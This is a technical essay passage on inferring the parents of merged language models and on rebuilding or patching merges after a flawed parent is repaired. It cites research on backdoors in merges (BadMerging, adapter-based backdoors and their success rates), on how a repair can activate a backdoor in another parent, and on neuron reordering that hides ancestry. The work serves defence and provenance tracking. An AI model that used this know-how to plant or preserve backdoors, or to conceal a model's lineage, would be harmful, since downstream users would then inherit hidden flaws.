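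Newer research still assumes that each model has one parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds trees without access to the weights, using the probabilities that models assign to sample texts. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's examples, and later generations inherit the increase, so a child should differ from its parent by a gain on a single task. The main method identified the correct parent for 74% of the models in 25 small trees when it used the original training examples, and for 56% when it used new examples of the same kind. With access to the weights, a tree based on distances found every link, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

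Ogawa and colleagues explicitly exclude merging, and their scoring rule would probably give wrong results for merged models because it counts a mixture of gains and losses as evidence against a parent link. For example, a merge of a mathematics model and a summarising model would probably be better at summarising and worse at mathematics than its mathematics parent.

A merge's position relative to its base is much easier to establish. Li, Zeng and colleagues compare three related models at a time. The directions from a parent to two of its fine-tunes are almost at right angles. The directions from one of those fine-tunes to the parent and to the sibling partly coincide, with a cosine of 0.71 if both fine-tunes changed equally, so the model with the lowest cosine is probably the parent. This rule correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of known parent-child pairs. It also identified TIES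 and slerp merges as descendants of their shared base 96% to 97% of the time, but it can't be used to identify which fine-tunes went into them.

### The Atlas method

Horwitz and colleagues dropped the assumption that a family must be a tree. Their method for completing the lineage graph works as follows:

1. Take the weights of 100 neurons from each model and calculate the distance between every two models.
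2. Sort the models by upload date and look for each one's parent only among earlier uploads, since parents nearly always come first.
3. Keep one copy of each set of exact duplicates as a possible parent. Treat the other copies, and all quantized models, as having no children.
4. If a merge's model card gives its parents, use those.
5. Otherwise, choose one parent from the closest relatives.

The choice in step 5 depends on how the relatives arose. Versions saved during a single training run form a chain, in which the closest earlier model is the parent. A developer who fine-tunes one model many times with different settings produces a fan, in which siblings can be closer to one another than to their parent. The method treats the relatives as a chain if models with similar weights also have similar upload dates. Otherwise it picks the oldest close relative.

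The researchers tested the method on three families from Hugging Face. The table shows the share of models for which each method found the right parents.

| Family | MoTHer | Atlas method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 85% |

Much of the improvement comes from rules based on how people use the hub. Without the rule for quantized models, accuracy on the Llama family falls from 80% to 37%, because a quantized copy is almost as close to the original's children as the original is.

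These results provide little evidence about undeclared merges. The method copies a merge's parents from its model card when it can. Removing this step lowers accuracy by only 0.3 to 4 points, because merges are a small part of each family. The published pseudocode assigns a single parent to a merge with no declared parents, and the method never estimates how much each parent contributed.

Wrong links add up over generations, just as missing ones do. At 80% accuracy per link, only about half of three-link chains would be entirely right.

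### How modelDNA estimates a recipe

Bin Adil and Aamir wrote modelDNA, the program that can estimate each parent's share from samples of the weights. Safetensors files begin with an index of their tensors, so the program can download only the stretches of weights it needs. It takes 32 stretches of 16,384 numbers from each large weight matrix it uses. Their positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the program samples any two models of the same shape at the same places.

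This matters because most merging methods produce a weighted sum of the parents, or something close to one. If every weight in a merge is 60% of one parent's value plus 40% of another's, so is every sampled weight. The program can therefore work with the samples alone:

m ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Here m is the list of weights sampled from the merge, w₁ to wₙ are the matching lists from the candidate parents, and c₁ to cₙ are the unknown coefficients. Least squares, a standard statistical method, finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

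Without a further restriction, this fit fails. In the earlier example, one weight is 1.20 in parent A, 0.90 in parent B and 1.05 in their equal average. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 fit this weight, but so do 0.875 and 0. Adding more weights doesn't reliably settle the question, because real parents are nearly identical. A, B and the merge have almost the same value at each position, so every equation reduces to c₁ + c₂ ≈ 1. How that total divides between A and B depends on tiny differences, so small errors can change the answer greatly. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the result of the unrestricted fit as noise.

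The solution is to require the coefficients to add up to exactly 1. The program can then subtract one model, normally the shared base b, from all the others:

m − b ≈ c₁(w₁ − b) + c₂(w₂ − b) + … + cₙ(wₙ − b)

The large values that all the models share are gone, and each bracket now contains one parent's task vector. These vectors are nearly at right angles, so changing one parent's coefficient has an effect that changes to the others can't reproduce, which makes the fit stable. If the example has only two candidates, subtracting B gives 1.05 − 0.90 = c₁ × (1.20 − 0.90), whose only solution is c₁ = 0.5. The restriction excludes few real recipes, because the base's coefficient can make up whatever share is left by the parents' coefficients.

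Any near relative fits closely, so a close fit doesn't prove that a model is a merge. The program therefore finds the best single parent and measures how much of the remaining error disappears when it allows a mixture of parents. The error falls by nearly 100% for an exact merge and by about 40% for a merge that someone later fine-tuned. It can fall by about 25% for a sibling of one candidate, so the program certifies a merge only at 30% or more.

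### Tests on three published models

The clearest result came from NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, a merge of two Mistral fine-tunes. Its recipe changes the mix from layer to layer, in opposite directions for the attention and feed-forward blocks. The estimated mix matched the published curve almost exactly for attention and had a correlation of 0.970 with it for feed-forward. The one visible error was in the first layer, where the parents are almost identical, so the data can't determine their shares. A mixture left 78% less error than the best single parent, so the program certified the merge.

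The program estimated overall shares of 64% for one parent and 36% for the other, but both published curves average 50% across the layers. The discrepancy probably arises because least squares gives more influence to layers where the parents differ most. An estimated share for a whole model can therefore differ from the share in its recipe, and the layer-by-layer figures are a safer guide.

Monarch-7B is a harder case, a `dare_ties` merge of three closely related models with a density of 0.6.

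| | First parent | Second parent | Third parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published coefficient | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Estimate | 0.371 | 0.347 | 0.291 |

The estimates were very good, and the one for the base was correctly close to zero, but the program did not certify a merge. Allowing a mixture removed only 22% of the remaining error because of the random noise DARE had added. At this density, DARE adds a variance of about 0.67d² to a change d, so the noise is nearly as large as the changes. Two of the parents also had task vectors with a correlation of 0.987, which triggered a warning that their individual shares might be unreliable.

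AlphaMonarch-7B has only one parent, Monarch-7B. When the candidates were Monarch-7B and two unrelated decoys, the program gave Monarch-7B a coefficient of 1.000 and the decoys coefficients near zero, and correctly reported a single parent.

### What the program can't recover

All three tests began with a list of candidates that included the true parents. For an undeclared merge, someone has to compile that list. The program's first scan doesn't help much, because it compares a model with 37 pretrained models and suggests a merge only if the model matches two different families. Most merges stay within one family. The scan placed AlphaMonarch in the right family but did not detect the merge in its history.

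Bin Adil and Aamir plan to make the program suggest candidates. One way is to compare task vectors. If a merge is an equal average of n parents whose task vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, its own task vector has a cosine of 1/√n with each of theirs. That is 0.71 for two parents, 0.5 for four and 0.22 for twenty, all far above the 0.0006 typical of siblings. Sampling all 17,500 models in the family around Mistral-7B, at two minutes each, would take about 24 days on one connection. The shortlist would also include other merges of the same parents, and upload dates could rule out only some of them.

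If the list omits a parent, earlier ancestors can look like parents. When the developers left Monarch off the list for AlphaMonarch but included some of Monarch's own parents, one of these grandparents received a coefficient of 0.44. No parent has a coefficient above 0.36 in Monarch's recipe, so the 0.44 did not measure a real share. However, the program did not classify the result as a merge. Mistaking a grandparent for a parent is less serious for tracing flaws, because a grandparent is still an ancestor, than omitting a parent that is itself flawed.

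Some sibling models are too similar to tell apart. Li, Zeng and colleagues found three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from three publishers, whose task vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.9999 with one another. If one of them were used in a merge, it would be nearly impossible to tell which from the weights. This matters little for a flaw in the weights, since models that similar probably share it, but a licence condition could apply to only one of the three.

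modelDNA rejects layer-stacked merges because their layers no longer line up with the parents'. Its scan also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Comparing every layer with every other should make copied layers easy to recognise, but modelDNA doesn't yet do this. It also can't read models published only as older PyTorch files. Reordering a model's neurons to hide its ancestry defeats most of the program's comparisons, although one of its four measures is designed to withstand this.

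### Fingerprints after merging

Other methods test for one suspected ancestor at a time. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a claimed parent and child are related, and lists merging among the ways a thief might disguise a stolen model. To use such a test on a merged model, an investigator would have to repeat it for every possible parent.

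Many of these methods rely on a fingerprint, a characteristic that identifies a model and its descendants. Some fingerprints occur naturally. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a model pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "never" and "always", and record how its attention shifts. A merge of three fine-tunes had similarity scores of 0.97, 0.96 and 1.00 with its parents, whereas unrelated families score below 0.22. *FNF* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on which parts of a network are active together. This fingerprint also matched EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of the same three models, to its origins.

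These scores show that a natural fingerprint survives merging, but not that it can identify the parents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report no score for a relative that was not in the merge. In their other tests, all six models derived from Llama-2-7B scored above 0.98 against it, so an uninvolved sibling might well score as high as a parent. Their fingerprint can also detect influence that didn't pass through the weights. It gave scores of about 0.79 for two models that had influenced FuseLLM-7B only through their outputs, while a direct comparison of the weights gave 0.02 and 0.

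Developers can also train a secret fingerprint into a model before release, usually a particular answer to a particular prompt. It works like a harmless backdoor, and how well it survives merging varies as much as it does for other backdoors.

| Fingerprint | Result after merging | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HashChain, which uses natural-sounding prompts | mostly gone when the marked model has a weight of 0.5 to 0.6 | *DNF* (2026) |
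| HashChain, in another experiment | ineffective even at a weight of 0.8 | *CTCC* (2025) |
| Perinucleus, with 1,024 fingerprints in one model | over 60% still work at the higher weights tested | *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) |
| MergePrint, designed to survive merging | still detectable in an equal merge of six models | *MergePrint* (2024) |

*DNF* reports that fingerprints with rare words as triggers last much longer than HashChain. When two parents each had a MergePrint fingerprint, the developers could still detect both after merging. A developer who used such a fingerprint could therefore recognise merges of their model without a candidate list. But the fingerprint has to be in place before release, so it doesn't help with the millions of models already published.

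Watermarks, which leave a statistical pattern in all the text a model writes, tend to fade in merges. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that makes them more durable. Each training step temporarily averages the model with its unmarked original and trains the model so that the average still produces the pattern. With slerp merges, this raised the share of texts with a detectable watermark by an average of 25 percentage points, and it also helped in merges of merges. However, a base model's watermark also appears in all its fine-tunes, so it can't distinguish one from another.

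### What error rates mean across millions of models

An error rate that looks negligible in a small test can produce many false positives on a hub with 2.9 million models. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false positives in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, but a test of that size can't rule out a true rate as high as 2.8% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, comparing one flawed model with every model on the hub would produce about 80,000 false positives. The real number would be much lower because most models have the wrong shape and can be ruled out immediately, but the test is too small to establish how much lower.

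Li, Zeng and colleagues report a larger test of an existing method that compares models' outputs. The method found 146 of 160 related pairs, or 91%, and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At those rates, a search of the whole hub for a model with 100 undeclared descendants would return about 91 of them and about 1,200 unrelated models, so only 7% of the results would be real descendants.

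A search restricted to one family of 17,500 models would produce only about seven false alarms if the same error rate applied, but the error rate among related models is unknown. Both tests measured errors on unrelated models, and Bin Adil and Aamir deliberately left out wrong parents from the same family because those models share ancestry. Someone looking for a merge's parents has to choose among such relatives. Until someone measures the error rate for that choice, an inferred parent is a good reason to test a merge for a flaw, but a weak basis for a public claim about where the merge came from.

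## Rebuilding merges after a parent is repaired

When a developer publishes a repaired version of a flawed model, its existing descendants keep their old weights, and someone has to rebuild each one. Redoing a fine-tune means repeating the training, which requires the original data. Redoing a merge is much easier if its recipe is complete, because anyone can download the parents, substitute the repaired one and run the merging program again.

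Recomputing a merge takes minutes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MergePipe*, timed ordinary merges of fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B on a server without graphics cards. Averaging two models took 31 seconds, and averaging twenty took 6 minutes. Merging with TIES took nearly 7 minutes for two models and 20 minutes for twenty. Arcee AI says a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory is enough to speed up mergekit.

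### Parents before children

If several generations descend from the flawed model, the order of rebuilding matters. In the earlier example, Medic-German is a fine-tune of Medic, Blend is 60% Coder-Chat and 40% Medic, and Remix is an equal average of Blend and Medic-German. After Medic's developer removes a backdoor, the rebuilding proceeds as follows.

| Step | Model | Made from | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
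| 1 | Medic | old Medic | repair |
| 2 | Medic-German | new Medic | repeat the fine-tuning |
| 2 | Blend | Coder-Chat, new Medic | rerun the recipe |
| 3 | Remix | new Blend, new Medic-German | rerun the recipe |

The two models in step 2 don't depend on each other, but Remix has to be rebuilt after both. If Remix's publisher reran the recipe as soon as the new Blend appeared, the old Medic's share of Remix would fall only from 70% to 50%, because Medic-German would still contain the old weights.

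Software can find a safe order by counting, for each affected descendant, the parents that still need rebuilding. It starts with the models whose count is zero, and each time a model is rebuilt, it lowers the count of that model's children by one. Breadth-first search does not always find the descendants in a safe order. If Remix had Medic as a third parent, the search would find Remix in the same round as Blend and might list it before Blend. As with the share calculation, someone has to resolve any false loop in the records first.

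One fine-tune can delay rebuilding every merge descended from it. If nobody still has the German training data, Medic-German can't be retrained. Remix's publisher can then leave it out or use another German model, but either choice produces a different Remix.

Mergekit-multi handles the merge order automatically, but by default it skips any intermediate merge whose folder already contains a finished model. Rerunning it in the old folder after changing a parent could therefore reuse the flawed intermediate merge. Using an empty folder or the `--no-lazy` option avoids this.

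### What prevents a faithful rebuild

Rerunning a merge requires every parent, including those that had no flaw, so one deleted model can block it. A changed parent is harder to notice than a deleted one. If the recipe identifies parents only by name, the program downloads the current weights under each name, which may include changes unrelated to the repair.

Before rebuilding a merge with the repaired parent, it is a good precaution to run the original recipe with the original parents and compare the result with the published merge. If the weights match apart from rounding, the recipe is complete. If they don't, a parent has changed, the method dropped weight changes at random, or the publisher altered the model after merging.

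DARE fails this check unless the publisher recorded the random seed. Goddard (2024), in *phi-2-merge / mergekit /options.py*, made the seed a command-line option with no default, so many publishers probably never set one. At a density of 0.5, about half of the changes are kept in one run and dropped in another run with a different seed. The new merge can still be usable, but if it behaves differently from the old one, the cause could be either the repair or the new random draw. Building several versions with different seeds would show how much the draw affects the merge.

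Fine-tuning after the merge is a bigger obstacle, because the recipe doesn't cover it. Without the training data, a publisher could try to transfer the later changes:

new model = rebuilt merge + (published model − original merge)

This requires an exact copy of the original merge, which anyone can recreate if the recipe passes the check above. The transferred changes come from training that started from the flawed weights, so they may fit the new weights badly or bring back part of the flaw.

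Unpublished intermediate merges make rebuilding harder even when all the original models are public. If BioMistral-7B needed a repair, only someone with the unpublished recipe for `first-merge` could rebuild the final merge in the mergekit-multi documentation. Legion V2.1 would be easier to rebuild because the recipe for its parent, L2-MERGE1, is public. After a repair to Negative_LLAMA_70B, Tarek07 would rebuild L2-MERGE1 and then Legion. Both recipes drop changes at random, so repeating them exactly would require the random seed for each.

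### Subtracting the flawed parent instead

If rerunning the merge is impossible, one alternative is to subtract the flawed parent's task vector from it. Whether this works depends mainly on the merging method. The table uses the earlier example weight, which is 1.00 in the base, 1.20 in the flawed parent A and 0.90 in parent B. The last row adds parent C, where the weight is 0.85.

| Merge | Merged weight | After subtracting A's change | Rebuilt without A |
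|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, coefficients of 1 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Equal average | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| TIES | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| TIES with C | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.875 |

For task arithmetic, subtracting A's change gives exactly the merge that would have existed without A. For the equal average, subtraction removes A's change but leaves B's at half strength, and doubling the remaining change corrects this. In the third row, TIES had discarded B's change, and subtraction can't restore it. In the last row, TIES had discarded A's change, so subtracting it moves the weight well outside the range of all the parents. With DARE at a density of 0.5, subtraction gives the right result on average, but each result is off by 0.20 because A's change entered the merge either doubled or not at all.

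In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) use exact subtraction to delete people's data from a merged model. They fine-tune a separate model for each person, add up the task vectors and discard the separate models. To delete one person's data, they retrain that person's model and subtract its task vector. For 500 Twitter users, this took about 1/250 of the computation needed to retrain one model on the remaining data. The retrained model must match the discarded one exactly, which requires the same random seed, software and hardware. For a public merge, retraining is unnecessary as long as somebody still has the flawed parent's weights. It would therefore be wiser for a hub to keep a restricted copy of a flawed model than to delete it completely, because the copy can be used to repair the model's descendants.

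If a repaired version of the parent exists, a similar calculation can replace the flawed parent without losing its skills:

new merge = old merge + c × (repaired parent − flawed parent)

Here c is the coefficient the merge applied to the parent. For linear averaging and task arithmetic, this method gives the same result as a full rebuild, apart from rounding, as long as the flawed parent was not also the base. It doesn't need the other parents, so it still works if their owners have deleted them.

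Subtraction is riskier when it doesn't exactly reverse something the merge did. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason: a negative coefficient can remove one task and preserve an unrelated one, but this becomes harder as the tasks become more alike. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) found a similar problem in experiments on robot-control models. Subtracting a skill's task vector made the robot fail at that skill in all 20 trials, but the researchers could find a subtraction strength that removed one skill and spared the other in only two of five pairs of skills.

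The results are even worse when nobody knows which parent is flawed and the defender subtracts a stand-in for the flaw. Pawlak and colleagues reported that subtracting a simple backdoor of their own modestly reduced attack success, with almost no loss of accuracy. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried the same defence on merges of six CLIP models trained for different tasks.

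| Defence | Success of BadMerging backdoor | Average accuracy | Success of adapter-based backdoor | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 64% | 86% | 58% |
| Subtracting a stand-in | 64% | 43% | 9% | 39% |
| Merging in a protective model | 0.5% | 59% | 4% | 54% |

Subtraction worked much better against the backdoor an attacker had trained through an adapter, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 points in both cases. Pawlak and colleagues' merges combined ten models for a single task, which may explain why they lost so little accuracy. The protective model in the last row is Zhu and colleagues' own method. They search for distortions that set off backdoor-like behaviour in the merge, train a model to resist them, and average that model into the merge. The method needs 10,000 ordinary images but no knowledge of the trigger. A backdoor designed to defeat it succeeded only 2%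 of the time. The evidence covers only image classifiers.

Another approach uses the merged model to estimate what to subtract. *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) runs the model on examples of what it should forget and what it should keep, and records the inputs to each layer. It then looks for the smallest weight change that accounts for the model's response to the first set and has little effect on the second. The method removed whole classes from image classifiers, and a preliminary test extended it to a language model with 3 billion weights. It can't separate what should be forgotten from what should be kept when both use the same internal directions, as with a random selection of training examples, but it can detect this before changing the model. Using it on a backdoor would require examples containing the trigger, which a disclosure may not include.

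### Why the rebuilt merge needs its own test

Merging treats a repair like any other change to the parent's weights, and how well the repair survives depends on how the developer made it. If the repair returns the weights to where they were before the flaw, the linear methods pass on the full benefit, because nothing harmful is left to scale. If the developer leaves the flaw in place and trains the model to suppress it, a merge scales down both the flaw and the suppression, and the suppression may no longer offset the flaw. Added safety training carries a similar risk, as Hu and colleagues showed in merges with unaligned bases.

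TIES can lose a repair that consists of many small changes, because trimming may set them to zero. It can also discard a repair at positions where the other parents' changes have the opposite sign and outweigh it.

A successful repair can expose a different flaw. If a repair reduces A's change in the two-parent TIES example from +0.20 to +0.05, TIES selects the negative sign and B's change of −0.10 enters the merge in full. If B contains a backdoor that A's changes had kept out of the merge, repairing A could activate it.

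Updates also differ in how well they merge in general. In *Will it Merge?* (2026), researchers repeatedly merged the same update with different random partners and checked whether its knowledge survived. The knowledge in some updates survived much more consistently than chance would explain. Before releasing a repair, a developer could run a similar trial by merging the repaired parent with a few popular partners and testing the results.

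The rebuilt merge needs the test that revealed the original flaw, as well as general safety and skill tests. Quantized copies of the old merge also need replacing, because they still contain its weights.

### Systems that pass updates down

*MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system for this work, modelled on the version control program git. The system keeps a lineage graph in which each model can have a creation function, which is code that makes the model from its parents. This function contains the training procedure and the location of the data for a fine-tune, and would contain the recipe for a merge.

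When a user registers a new version of a model, MGit first creates an empty new version of every descendant and links it to the newest version of each parent. It then runs each new version's creation function once all its parents are ready. It never overwrites the old versions, because users may want to check the new ones first. Compression reduces the storage needed to keep both, by up to a factor of seven in the researchers' tests.

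Hao and colleagues trained a language model to cope with distorted text, then used MGit to rebuild the models fine-tuned from it for other tasks. Most of the rebuilt models handled distorted text better than before, although their own training data contained none. This is encouraging for repairs passed down through fine-tuning, but it doesn't show what happens in a merge. When MGit automatically adds existing models to the graph, it chooses only one parent for each, so users have to enter a merge's other parents themselves.

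MergePipe (Wang et al., 2026) is a system designed specifically for merging models. It divides the weights into blocks and saves a manifest with every merge, which identifies the base, the other parents, the merging method and the plan that the program followed. It also records which parents contributed to each block. After a flaw in a parent is disclosed, developers could use this record to find the blocks that contain that parent's weights and recompute only those. A manifest never changes once published, and an interrupted merge doesn't leave a half-finished model.

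MergePipe saves time by limiting how much it reads from the parents. With twenty parents, it read about 2% of the data that an ordinary merge did. It produces a different model from a full merge with the same recipe, so a faithful rebuild has to reuse the saved plan. A new plan might select different blocks, because the program ranks them partly by how far each parent differs from the base, and a repair can change that difference.

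### Bills of materials and signatures

MGit and MergePipe help people who keep their models inside one system. Sharing the same information between organisations requires a common format, such as a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The two main bill-of-materials formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both cover AI models. CycloneDX 1.6 can list all the parents of a merge in its `pedigree` field, and SPDX 3.0 can link a merge to each of its parents with a `descendantOf` relationship.

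Neither version has a dedicated field for a parent's coefficient. A publisher could put it in a general-purpose field, such as CycloneDX's `properties`, but other software could interpret it only if everyone used the same labels. It is unclear whether anyone uses these formats for merges. Mergekit doesn't generate a bill of materials, so a publisher would have to make one separately.

The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool signs a list of hashes of a model's files, which lets users check who signed them and whether they have changed since. If the recipe is among those files, the signature reveals later edits to it but doesn't prove that it was accurate. A stronger record would be one signed statement containing the hashes of all the parents and the finished merge, the recipe, the program version and the random seed. SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built,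 already has places for such inputs and settings. Anyone with the same parents could then check the statement by running the merge again.
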